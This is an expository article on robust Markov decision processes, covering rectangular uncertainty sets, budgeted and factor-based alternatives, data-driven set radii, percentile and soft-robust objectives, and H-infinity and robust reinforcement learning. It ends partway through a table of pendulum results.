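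Randomising has drawbacks in some applications. A hospital would find it hard to explain why it chose a patient's treatment at random, and a self-driving car that reacts differently to identical situations is harder to predict and certify. The best probabilities can also be irrational, so that an algorithm can only approximate them. Grand-Clément gives a two-state problem, specified using only simple fractions and whole numbers, in which the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

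S-rectangularity also doesn't link worst-case choices across states. It only links the choices for different actions within the same state. Each step of the ten-step chain is a separate state with one action, so the s-rectangular value is still 0.197.

### Static and dynamic adversaries

Errors can be linked over time as well as across states. Iyengar calls his usual adversary "dynamic", meaning that it can choose a new distribution whenever the same state and action recur. A static adversary must choose one distribution for each state and action and keep it.

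The three-state example shows how much this can matter. Suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1, so that one action always reaches the good state and the other never does. Against a dynamic adversary, what happened on the last trip is no guide to the next, and the best guarantee is again 2.37, from tossing a coin every time. Against a static adversary, the policy needs to toss the coin only once. If the chosen action reaches the good state, the policy repeats it forever, and if not, it switches. Grand-Clément gives the return as

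$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

which is 4.29 at $\gamma=0.9$, about 80 per cent more. The policy has to remember the first trip, so no stationary policy can match it.

Iyengar proves that any stationary policy has the same worst-case return whether or not Nature can change its choice between visits to a state. Once the policy is fixed, Nature faces an ordinary planning problem, which has an optimal solution that makes the same choice on every visit. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider had shown this equality for the best policies and convex sets. Iyengar's result covers every stationary policy and does not require convexity.

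Iyengar adds that stationary policies are nevertheless not optimal against a static adversary, and points to Cover's "universal" policies, which adapt to past outcomes. This is true of the example above, where the set has only two kernels and the distributions for different actions can't be chosen separately. For his own sa-rectangular sets, however, a policy that learns may earn more when the true kernel is milder than the worst case, but it cannot offer a better guarantee. If Nature can attain the worst distribution for each state and action in the solution of the robust Bellman equation, these distributions together form one fixed kernel that a static adversary can use, because the choices are separate. Under that kernel the ordinary Bellman equation has the same solution as the robust one, so no policy, with or without memory, can earn more than the robust value.

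Filling in the gaps in a set can remove the benefit of learning in the same way. If $p$ may take any value from 0 to 1, a static adversary picks $p = 1/2$, which makes both actions equally good and brings the guarantee back down to 2.37. Learning then doesn't improve the worst-case value, although a policy that learns would do much better whenever $p$ is near 0 or 1.

### A known probability becomes uncertain

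Iyengar calls rectangularity "particularly troublesome" over an infinite horizon, where the system keeps returning to the same states. The time scale can affect whether the assumption is reasonable. In a road network, traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, but a data network runs so much faster that a packet may return to a node before the delays have changed.

He thinks the assumption is often suitable over a finite horizon, because the sources of error in different periods are typically independent. But he also gives a finite example in which it fails, adapted from Epstein and Schneider's dynamic version of Ellsberg's urn problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and then reveals its colour.

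Let $\alpha$ be the unknown probability of blue. The probability that the ball is not green is $\tfrac13+\alpha$, and the probability that it is red given that it is not green is $\tfrac13/(\tfrac13+\alpha)$. Their product is one third, since 30 of the 90 balls are red.

A rectangular set allows a different value, $\alpha'$, at the second stage. The probability of red becomes

$$\frac13\cdot\frac{\tfrac13+\alpha}{\tfrac13+\alpha'}$$

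Suppose the urn holds between 15 and 45 blue balls, so that $\alpha$ lies between one sixth and one half. The worst case at the first stage is 15 blue balls, which makes "not green" least likely. The worst case at the second stage is 45, which makes red least likely among the remaining balls. Combining the two gives red a probability of 0.2, although its actual probability is exactly one third. A robust planner would therefore turn down a bet on red in favour of a certain 0.25. For a bet on blue, a low $\alpha$ is worst at both stages, so the rectangular answer is correct. The amount of caution that rectangularity adds depends on the reward as well as the uncertainty set.

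Iyengar's result for stationary policies removes the problem of repeated visits to one state, but its static adversary still chooses separately for different states. His claim that the problems with rectangularity disappear for stationary policies is therefore too strong. In the urn problem, no state recurs, yet a policy that waits for the result still has the wrong worst-case value. The ten-step chain also has the wrong worst-case value even though no state recurs.

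### Why not use any set at all?

Finding the worst case among only the kernels that can occur, with all their links between states, would reduce this caution, but it is usually too hard to compute. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, report that Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved the problem NP-hard for general convex sets, both for evaluating a given policy and for finding the best one. Bagnell and colleagues' earlier finding that convex sets are tractable applied to a separate convex set for each state and action, and convexity does not help much once the states are linked.

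Grand-Clément's proof for policy evaluation, adapted from work by Goh and colleagues, shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether a map of places and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Each place becomes a state with only one action, and Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each place add up to one, as always, but the proof also requires the probabilities on the roads into each place to add up to one, which links the states.

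The system earns a point each time it is at the starting place, so Nature lowers the return by keeping it away for as long as possible. With $n$ places, the linking condition means that the average time between visits cannot exceed $n$ steps. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is about 1.54 for ten places and $\gamma=0.9$. Nature can reach this bound only if the system comes back after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a round trip through every place. A program that could always compute the worst-case return would therefore also solve the round-trip problem. The proof uses a convex set with flat faces, and the designer makes no decisions.

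With a rectangular set, one policy can be best from every starting point. Linking states adds computing time and can also make such a policy impossible. Grand-Clément shows that when one parameter affects two states in opposite ways, the best policy can depend on the probability of starting in each.

### Limiting how many errors occur

One compromise keeps a separate uncertainty set for each state and action but lets at most $k$ of them differ from the nominal model, where the designer chooses the budget $k$. Mannor, Mebel and Xu named this approach "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) describes it and extends the theory. With $k=2$, the robot in the ten-step chain crosses the floor and has a worst-case success probability of 0.479.

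The chain is an easy case because its steps are identical and always come in the same order. In general, the limit on total deviation links all the states again, and Mannor and colleagues found that even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain. They also found that the problem is tractable in two cases. If only the rewards can deviate, the designer can compute the best randomised policy efficiently. If both the policy and Nature can react to what has happened so far, dynamic programming works.

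Reacting helps when both sides can observe how much of the budget remains, because the remaining budget then becomes part of the state. At each step Nature either leaves the nominal distribution alone and keeps its $k$ deviations, or uses one and continues with $k-1$. The recursion is exact for these enlarged states, and it computes $k+1$ values for each original state instead of one. Mannor and colleagues later generalised the idea to sets they called k-rectangular.

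This version assumes that Nature can choose where to place errors as events unfold, which can make it more pessimistic than a version that fixes the list of $k$ errors in advance. The two give the same answer for the chain, but in a problem with many branches, Nature can save its errors for whichever branch the system enters.

Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder still. Wu and colleagues give a small example in which a policy that mixes two actions evenly guarantees half a point, while every deterministic policy guarantees nothing. They prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two time periods and only one final reward that can deviate. For that case, they give an efficient algorithm that achieves roughly a fifth of the best possible guarantee. When transition probabilities can deviate, it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy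 guarantees more than zero, even with a budget of two. So unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm for this case can always achieve a fixed fraction of the best guarantee.

The budget also has to match the cause of the errors. A limit of two makes sense for ten independent measurement errors. For the floor that may be wet, the same limit would give a guarantee of 0.479, although the true worst case is 0.197. The model is less conservative because it excludes some kernels, so the guarantee fails if a common cause can produce them.

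### Limiting how fast conditions change

Many physical quantities change gradually, as when tyres wear or batteries drain. An adversary that can change a parameter only slightly at each step can model this. It lies between the static adversary, which keeps the parameter fixed, and the dynamic one, which can make it jump.

If the slip probability in the chain starts at 0.05 and can rise by at most 0.005 per step, the worst-case chance of crossing is 0.471, and the robot chooses to cross. If it can rise by 0.01 per step, the worst-case chance falls to 0.367, and the robot uses the bench. These figures assume that the starting slip probability is known. If Nature can start it at 0.15, the limit on later changes makes no difference, and the worst-case chance is again 0.197.

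As with the budget, adding information to the state makes the recursion valid again. If the state includes the current slip probability, Nature's options depend only on the state, so it can choose separately in each one. This takes a great deal of computation when several parameters vary. Recording friction, mass and wind at 20 levels each multiplies the number of states by 8,000.

The policy must also be able to observe the parameter. A robot that cannot measure the friction under its wheels has to infer it from past slips, so the value computed for the enlarged state is only an upper limit on what the robot can guarantee.

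### Building kernels from shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement link the states in another way. They assume that a small number of factors determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor $w_i$ is a distribution over next states, and each state and action mixes the same $r$ factors with known weights:

$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i$$

The weights $u^i_{sa}$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Nature chooses each factor independently from its own set $\mathcal W^i$. Uncertainty sets built this way are called r-rectangular. For example, two states that depend only on the same factor must have identical next-state distributions. An s-rectangular set that contains all these kernels must also contain kernels in which the two distributions differ.

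Factor-based sets seem to avoid the main drawbacks of the other repairs. The best policy is stationary and deterministic, and a form of robust value iteration finds it efficiently. In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that the policy from a factor-based set had a higher return under the nominal model and better empirical performance than the policy from an s-rectangular set. They concluded that factor-based sets are less conservative.

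Later work changed the interpretation of that result. In the model, the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. The worst-case result of an action is then

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,\min_{w_i\in\mathcal W^i}\mathbb E_{w_i}[v]$$

The minimum for each factor does not depend on the state or action, so the distribution with the lowest expected future value is the worst one in every state. Nature would choose it everywhere even without the link. Removing the link therefore enlarges the set but does not change the worst-case return of any stationary policy.

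Li and Shapiro (2023) show in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* that any r-rectangular problem can be rewritten as an s-rectangular one. Grand-Clément and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and show that the smallest rectangular set containing the factor-based set gives the same worst-case returns. So the advantage in Goyal and Grand-Clément's examples cannot have come from linking the states. Their s-rectangular set must have differed from the factor-based one in another way, most likely by allowing larger errors within each state. Factors are still a sensible way to describe what may go wrong, and they can produce a smaller set than separate error limits for every state.

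If the reward depends on the next state, the link between states matters again, and the recursion can give too low a value. Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability and makes one move, to X or to Y. From A it earns a point for reaching X, and from B for reaching Y. A shared factor makes the probability $p$ of moving to X the same in both rooms, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot's expected reward is $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)$, or 0.5, for every $p$. The recursion gives 0.4 because it picks the worst $p$ for each room separately, 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B.

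### How far can rectangularity be relaxed?

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that s-rectangular sets, which include sa-rectangular sets as a special case, are the only uncertainty sets that allow a step-by-step equation to find the worst-case return of every stationary policy for every possible reward. This is a precise version of Iyengar's 2002 assertion that the robust Bellman equation gives the robust value if and only if the set is rectangular. Iyengar's version is not quite right for a particular reward. In the wet floor example, a single slip probability governs all ten steps, so the set is not rectangular, yet the recursion gives the correct value of 0.197.

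The recursion solves a separate minimisation for each state. Their proof uses the fact that this is exact when a single kernel in the set solves every minimisation. A product of separate sets always contains such a kernel. For any other set, some choice of rewards makes the minimising kernels for two states incompatible, as in the example of rooms A and B.

If rewards cannot depend on the next state, the condition is weaker and more sets satisfy it. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct several new such sets. But each is equivalent to some rectangular set, both for evaluating policies and for choosing the best one, so none can give a less cautious assessment than a rectangular model. In his 2026 notes, Grand-Clément therefore describes rectangularity as, in some sense, the weakest assumption that preserves the convenient properties of ordinary planning.

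Li and Shapiro define a game in which Nature may choose a new kernel from the set at each stage and in each state, and they show that a recursion solves this game even if the set is not rectangular. The solution may be wrong for a designer who wants to know about one fixed kernel, because it assumes an adversary that can switch between kernels. Li and Shapiro give a condition under which the two problems have the same answer. It covers a broad class of sets that includes all sa-, s- and r-rectangular ones.

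Grand-Clément and colleagues' theorem covers equations with one value for each original state, so it does not rule out methods that add a remaining budget or a slowly changing parameter to the state. They also note that designers can use approximations, or algorithms written for sets with a special structure. But a designer who wants an exact recursion over the original states for any reward has to use a rectangular set, and can make it less conservative only by changing which distributions it allows within each state.

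## How large should the set of possible environments be?

A designer who keeps a rectangular set still has to decide how many distributions to allow for each state and action. A set that is too small may leave out the true kernel, and one that is too large makes the policy too cautious.

### Setting the radius from data

Iyengar calculates the radius of the relative-entropy set from a confidence level and a sample count. Let $n$ be the number of times a state and action appear in the data, $q$ the observed frequencies of the next states, and $p$ their true distribution. When $n$ is large, $2n\,D(p\,\|\,q)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $|S|-1$ degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of next states because the probabilities must add up to one. For confidence level $\omega$ the radius is therefore

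$$t=\frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n}$$

where $F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)$ is the value that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability $\omega$.

With three next states and 95 per cent confidence, the chi-squared value is 5.99, so 100 samples give a radius $t$ of about 0.03. By Pinsker's inequality, Nature can move at most $\sqrt{t/2}$ of the probability, which is about 12 per cent here. With 100 next states, the chi-squared value is 123.2, so 100 samples give a radius of about 0.62 and the limit rises to about 55 per cent. For example, if all 100 next states had appeared equally often, Nature could raise the combined probability of the worst 30 from 0.30 to about 0.83.

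The formula is unreliable in the larger case because it assumes many observations of each next state, and here each is observed only once on average. If the 100 next states are equally likely, a sample of 100 will miss about 37 of them. Every distribution in a relative-entropy set, whatever the set's radius, gives these unseen states zero probability, so the set almost certainly excludes the true distribution even though it is very large. This can also happen with three next states. If one has a true probability of 0.01, a sample of 100 misses it 37 per cent of the time.

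Other methods avoid the large-sample approximation. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes sets built from exact binomial confidence intervals for the probability of each next state. If a next state never appears in 100 samples, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to about 0.036. If a state and action have no data, their set contains all distributions. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) studies sets defined by a distance and a radius. Under conditions on the distance, it proves guarantees both for finite samples and as the sample size grows to infinity.

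The first increases in the radius usually lower the worst-case value the most. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an example with four next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 and nominal probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal average is 2.6. An L1 radius of 0.4 lowers the worst-case average by 0.6, to 2.0, but lowering it by another 0.6, to 1.4, takes a further 0.6 of radius. At a radius of 1.8 the average reaches 1.0, the value of the worst state, and can fall no further. The worst-case distribution shifts probability away from the best state first, so later increases in the radius have less effect. The paper's algorithm computes this whole curve efficiently, so a designer can see how much each radius would lower the value in a single update.

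### Covering every state and action

These confidence levels apply to one state-action pair at a time. If an environment has 100 such pairs, with independent samples for each, the chance that all 100 of the 95 per cent sets contain their true distributions is 0.6 per cent.

The usual remedy is to apply the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. To keep the total failure probability below $\delta$, the designer limits the failure probability for each state-action pair to $\delta/(|S||A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 100 pairs and an overall confidence level of 95 per cent, each set needs a level of 99.95 per cent. For three next states and 100 samples, this raises Iyengar's radius from 0.030 to 0.076.

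Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe a common alternative that is valid for any sample size. It combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, and gives an L1 set with radius

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

The bound includes the factor $2^{|S|}$ because it must hold for every possible group of next states. With 100 states, 10 actions and 100 samples of each state-action pair, the radius at 95 per cent confidence is 1.26, so Nature can move up to 63 per cent of the probability. Reducing this to 10 per cent takes about 4,000 samples of each pair, or four million in all.

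Much of the set's size comes from not knowing which next states are good. Petrik and Russell show that if the designer knows how the states rank by value, $|S|$ can replace $2^{|S|}$ in the formula. This reduces the radius in the same example to 0.54.

### A guarantee without a confidence region

Petrik and Russell go further and argue that the set need not be a confidence region at all. Let $\hat v$ be the robust values that the planner has computed for its policy $\pi$, and let $p^*$ be the true distribution for a state and the action that $\pi$ takes there. The robust values are a valid lower bound on the true ones if, in every state,

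$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,\pi(s))}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p^*(s')\,\hat v(s')$$

The guarantee requires only that the set contain a distribution at least as bad as the true one, $p^*$, under the list of values $\hat v$, so the set may leave out $p^*$ itself. A set that contains $p^*$ meets this condition for every possible list of values.

In an example adapted from theirs, ten observed transitions lead to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times. The third state is worth one point and the others nothing, so the expected value is the probability of reaching the third state. The designer wants a lower bound on it with 90 per cent confidence. A Hoeffding region allows a probability as low as 0.03. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior over distributions gives 0.29, and any set in which the third state's lowest probability is 0.29 gives a valid guarantee. The prior explains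 little of this difference, because a one-sided exact binomial bound, which uses no prior, gives 0.27. Most of the gain comes from knowing in advance which next state is valuable.

In a full planning problem, the values and the best set depend on each other. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess at the values and builds a small set that is safe for them. It then solves the robust problem and enlarges the set to be safe for the resulting values as well, repeating until the set is already safe for the latest values. This loop may never end, so in the published version of *Beyond Confidence Regions*, RSVF switches to ordinary Bayesian regions after 100 rounds.

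Experiments compared RSVF with Hoeffding regions and with Bayesian credible regions, which are the smallest L1 sets around the average kernel that contain the true kernel with the required posterior probability. The simplest test used a single transition to one of five states with known values, repeated over 200 simulated datasets for each sample size. At 95 per cent confidence, a well-calibrated lower bound should exceed the true return about 5 per cent of the time. The RSVF bound exceeded it about that often, but the other two bounds never exceeded it, so they were lower than necessary. Planning with the average kernel alone gave the closest estimates but no meaningful guarantee.

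RSVF also gave the tightest bounds in two complete planning problems, RiverSwim (a standard small test problem) and a model of controlling a growing animal population. But none of the robust bounds, including RSVF's, exceeded the true return in either problem, and Petrik and Russell conclude that RSVF is too conservative. It still applies the union bound over states and actions and uses rectangular sets.

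Their measure of success was the distance between the guaranteed return and the true return of the best policy. This shows how informative the guarantee is, but not whether the chosen policy earned more. The guarantee also depends on the prior. The published version warns that RSVF does not work for someone who needs a frequentist guarantee, which must hold with the stated probability whatever the true kernel is.

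### Iyengar's optimal-stopping experiment

Iyengar used optimal-stopping problems to test how much return a planner loses by using his calibrated sets. In these problems, the state changes at random, and at each step the decision maker either stops and collects a reward that depends on the state, or pays to continue. He generated random transition matrices, rewards and costs for problems with 100 or 200 states and 10 or 20 decisions.

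For each problem he simulated one long run of the true system, a million steps in the case of 100 states, and estimated the transition matrix from it. He then computed a non-robust policy, the best one for the estimated matrix, and robust policies for relative-entropy sets at confidence levels from 5 to 95 per cent. He reported two ratios. The nominal ratio is the robust policy's return divided by the non-robust policy's, both under the estimated matrix. The worst-case ratio compares the two policies' lowest returns over the uncertainty set.

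At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy lost about 15 per cent of the nominal return, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times the non-robust policy's. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The sets were fairly small, since a million steps give each of 100 states about 10,000 visits on average. His formula then gives a radius of about 0.006, so less than 6 per cent of the probability can move at each step.

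The 250 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Iyengar measured the worst case over the same set he used to build the robust policy. That policy maximises the worst-case value over the set, so the ratio cannot fall below one. A fairer test would have compared both policies under the true matrix, which he generated himself, but he reports no such comparison, and the nominal ratio also uses the estimated matrix.

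The formula he prints for the non-robust policy's worst-case value is also a problem, because it takes the better of stopping and continuing at each step. That is the robust calculation, so the ratio would be exactly one. He presumably evaluated the non-robust policy's own choices instead. The experiments, which he calls "clearly quite preliminary", show that a policy can gain a lot in the modelled worst case for a modest loss under the nominal model, but not that the robust policy earns more when the estimate is wrong.

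### Weighing the nominal model against the worst case

Changing the radius is only one way to control caution. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), instead keep the set fixed and maximise a weighted sum of the nominal return and the worst-case return:

$$\lambda\,R(\pi,P_0)+(1-\lambda)\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P)$$

Here $P_0$ is the nominal model and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the workshop example from the previous section, the robot crosses with probability 0.599 on a dry floor and 0.197 on a wet one, and the bench is worth 0.40. The robot should cross if the nominal model's weight is above about 0.51.

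When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor's method computes the best policies for all weightings of nominal and worst-case performance in one procedure, so the designer can see the whole trade-off before choosing. They tested it on a problem in which the owner of a machine that wears out must decide at each stage whether to replace it at a known cost or keep running it at a cost known only to within a range. The policy that ignored uncertainty had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The fully robust policy had a nominal cost of 18.76, which was 12 per cent higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.68, which was 12 per cent lower. Other policies lay between these two.

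With uncertain transitions, the best policy may need to remember how it reached a state. Xu and Mannor give an example that weights nominal and worst-case performance equally. Two routes lead to the same choice between a certain 5 points and a gamble that yields 8 under the nominal model but 4 in the worst case. The first route always leads to this choice, and the gamble is better there because $8+4$ exceeds $5+5$. The second route leads to it only in the worst case, since under the nominal model the system goes elsewhere and receives 10 points. After the second route, the policy should take the certain 5, because only the worst case applies and the gamble would yield 4. A recursion with one value per state cannot represent both choices, and Xu and Mannor warn that the problem may be intractable in general.

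### Percentiles and averages over kernels

If the designer can assign probabilities to the kernels, the objective can use them directly. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) proposes percentile criteria. The usual version looks for the highest return $y$ that a policy reaches under all but a fraction $\delta$ of the possible kernels:

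$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\bigl[R(\pi,P)\ge y\bigr]\ge1-\delta$$

The probability is over the unknown kernel. $R(\pi,P)$ is already an average over random events under each kernel, so the criterion does not limit the risk of a bad run under a kernel that is good on average.

Suppose the workshop floor is wet with probability 0.1. At $\delta=0.05$ the criterion includes the wet floor, so crossing guarantees only 0.197 and the robot uses the bench. At $\delta=0.15$ the criterion excludes the wet floor, so crossing guarantees 0.599 and the robot crosses. It would still cross if a wet floor made success impossible, because the criterion ignores how bad the excluded cases are. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also criticizes the criterion for ignoring average performance, so that it cannot choose between two policies with the same percentile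 and different means.

The published version of *Beyond Confidence Regions* credits Delage and Mannor with showing that the percentile problem is NP-hard. Robust planning gives a tractable lower bound on its optimal value. If a set contains the true kernel with probability $1-\delta$, the robust value over that set cannot exceed the best percentile value. The confidence regions described above can therefore be seen as a cautious way to approximate this objective.

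Derman and colleagues proposed a milder objective in 2018, called soft-robust, which maximises the average return over a distribution on the uncertainty set. With a one-in-ten chance of a wet floor, crossing succeeds with an average probability of 0.559. Under this objective, the robot should cross unless the chance of a wet floor exceeds about 49 per cent. Because the objective is an average, it gives no guarantee for a day when the floor is wet.

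The average success probability also depends on whether the kernel stays fixed during the crossing. If each of the ten steps is separately wet with probability 0.1, the average slip probability is 0.06 at every step and the crossing succeeds with probability 0.539, so planning for the average kernel is enough. If the whole floor is either wet or dry, the crossing succeeds with probability 0.559, and no single average kernel represents the problem exactly.

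CVaR over the kernels averages the worst cases, so unlike a percentile it depends on how bad they are. If it averages the worst 20 per cent, half of those cases are wet, so crossing is worth 0.398 and the bench is very slightly better. At 30 per cent, crossing is worth 0.465.

All these objectives need a distribution over kernels, which the designer may not know well. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, require only nested sets, each with its own confidence level. A designer might know only that the floor is dry at least 80 per cent of the time and that the slip probability never exceeds 0.15. The worst distribution that fits these statements makes the floor wet 20 per cent of the time, so crossing is worth at least 0.518. A pure worst case over the larger set would ignore the first statement and give 0.197.

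### Robustness as a penalty

Regularisation adds a penalty to an objective to discourage solutions that depend too heavily on the data or on a particular model. For some uncertainty sets, robust planning is equivalent to ordinary planning with such a penalty. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) states this result for sets that contain every model within a given distance, the radius, of the nominal model. For an L1 set, the penalty is half the radius times the gap between the best and worst next-state values, which is the amount Iyengar's calculation subtracts from the nominal average. For a Euclidean set, the penalty is the radius times the square root of the summed squared differences between the next-state values and their unweighted mean.

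For s-rectangular sets, the penalty also depends on how the policy randomises. In the L1 case, it is proportional to the largest action probability. The adversary must divide one budget among all the actions in a state, so mixing two actions evenly halves the penalty compared with always choosing one of them. This resembles the common practice of rewarding a policy for acting randomly, but Kumar and colleagues note that that practice protects only against adversarial changes in the reward.

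The penalty makes a robust update about as fast as an ordinary one, but the simple formula allows negative probabilities. Suppose the next states are worth 10, 5 and 0 and the L1 radius is 0.2, as in the earlier example, but the nominal probabilities are now 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, which give an average of 4.75. The formula moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst and gives 3.75, even though this leaves the best state with a probability of $-0.05$. In the true worst case, the best state loses only the 0.05 it has and the middle state loses the other 0.05, which gives 4.0. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such a set "may include absurd models" and make policies more conservative than necessary. They accept this because the formula suits learning methods that have no explicit list of transition probabilities.

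## How did worst-case control reach problems too large for a table?

Robust value iteration has to visit every state, which is impossible when the states vary continuously, as a walking robot's do. Control engineers avoided this problem by studying systems simple enough for one formula to cover every state. Their method, H-infinity control, allows Nature a disturbance of any size but penalizes larger ones more, whereas Iyengar confines Nature to a set of distributions.

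### A disturbance that pays for its energy

H-infinity control limits how much any disturbance can raise the cost, relative to the disturbance's energy, which is the sum of its squares over time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, who train neural networks on a related ratio, write the quantity in discrete time as

$$\|T_\pi\|_\infty^2=\sup_{w\neq0}\frac{\sum_k\|y_k\|^2}{\sum_k\|w_k\|^2}$$

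Here $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$, $y_k$ contains the quantities the designer wants to keep small, and the system starts at rest. The ratio stays at or below $g^2$ if the total cost minus $g^2$ times the disturbance's energy is never positive. This gives a zero-sum game in which the controller minimises that difference and the disturbance maximises it. A smaller $g^2$ penalises the disturbance's energy less, which makes the adversary stronger.

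The smallest useful example has one state variable. The next position is $x'=x+u+w$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ the disturbance, and each step costs $x^2+u^2-g^2w^2$. Suppose the total cost from position $x$ is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Then

$$Px^2=\min_u\max_w\bigl\{x^2+u^2-g^2w^2+P(x+u+w)^2\bigr\}$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $u=-Px'$ and $w=Px'/g^2$. Substituting these into $x'=x+u+w$ shows that the best control is $u=-kx$, where the feedback gain $k$ equals $P-1$ and

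$$P=\frac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4}{1-1/g^2}}\right)$$

| Price $g^2$ | Feedback gain $k$ | Cost from $x=1$ with no disturbance | Cost per unit of energy under a steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no effective adversary) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 2.00 |

The last column comes from a constant push of size $w$. The position settles at $w/k$, where the control cancels the push, so the cost per step is $(1+1/k^2)\,w^2$. For these three gains, no other disturbance produces a higher cost per unit of energy.

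The first part of the protection adds little to the undisturbed cost. Moving from no adversary to $g^2=4$ raises that cost by 3.4 per cent and cuts the damage from a steady push by 24 per cent. Going on to $g^2=2$ raises the undisturbed cost by another 20 per cent and cuts the damage by a further 27 per cent.

Below $g^2=2$ the game has no finite solution. The terms in $w^2$ inside the braces add up to $(P-g^2)w^2$, so if $P$ exceeds $g^2$, the adversary can always gain by making the disturbance larger. At $g^2=2$, $P$ equals $g^2$. The controller with gain 1 cancels the whole position at every step, so a push $w$ adds $2w^2$ to the next step's cost, and the penalty $g^2w^2$ exactly offsets it. If $g^2$ is any smaller, every push produces a net increase, and the adversary can raise the cost without limit. Changing the gain doesn't help, because a smaller gain lets a steady push build up and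 a larger one overshoots. When the adversary is too strong, the designer therefore gets no controller at all, not even a very cautious one.

This method is useful against model errors as well as outside pushes. If the model is wrong, the state departs from its predicted path, and the designer can treat the departure as a disturbance that depends on the state. By the small gain theorem, the system stays stable if the controller keeps the ratio of error to disturbance at or below $g$ and the unknown model error turns error back into disturbance with a ratio below $1/g$. Both ratios use the square root of energy. In the example, suppose the true system is $x'=(1+d)x+u$, so that the model error acts as a disturbance $w=dx$. The theorem guarantees stability if $d$ is smaller than $k$ in absolute value. The controller designed without an adversary fails once $d$ reaches 0.618, while the one designed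 for $g^2=2$ works until $d$ reaches 1.

### Learning the disturbance

For linear systems with quadratic costs, engineers can find the controller by solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation. Nonlinear systems generally have no such formula. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000; journal version 2005), Morimoto and Doya proposed learning the solution by trial and error.

They add the disturbance's payment to the ordinary reward. The augmented reward is $q=r(x,u)+g^2w^\top w$, with a plus sign because the disturbance now tries to make the total small. They work in continuous time, where $f(x,u,w)$ is the rate of change of the state and a time constant $\tau$ does the job of the discount factor. The optimal value satisfies

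$$\frac{1}{\tau}V(x)=\max_u\min_w\left[r(x,u)+g^2w^\top w+\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}f(x,u,w)\right]$$

This is a robust Bellman equation in which a penalty replaces the uncertainty set. Iyengar's formula for relative-entropy sets also contains a penalty, since his $\beta$ is effectively Nature's penalty per unit of relative entropy. Iyengar calculates the penalty that fits a given radius, whereas Morimoto and Doya let the designer choose it. Morimoto and Doya warn that the equation has no solution if $g$ is too small, as in the scalar example.

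The method learns three functions without a model of the dynamics: a critic that estimates $V$, an actor that outputs the control and a disturber that outputs the disturbance. The actor and the disturber each add random noise to their outputs. When the result is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts towards the noise it just added and the disturber shifts away from its own. When the result is worse, both shift the other way.

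A second version uses a model that is linear in the control and the disturbance, so both can be computed directly from the slope of the learned value function. The worst disturbance pushes the state in the direction that lowers the value fastest, with a strength proportional to $1/g^2$.

Morimoto and Doya first checked the method on a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and the Riccati equation gives the right answer. The learned value function converged to that answer, and the actor and disturber came close to it. Learning started from a controller that already stabilized the pendulum.

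The harder task was to swing the pendulum up from below. An ordinary learner and the robust one, with $g=0.22$, trained on a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both learned to swing it up, and the ordinary controller needed fewer swings. When the weight rose to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded.

In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto varied the disturbance penalty and recorded the heaviest pendulum each controller could swing up and balance after training with a 1 kg pendulum.

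| $g$ | Heaviest pendulum (kg) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 1.70 |
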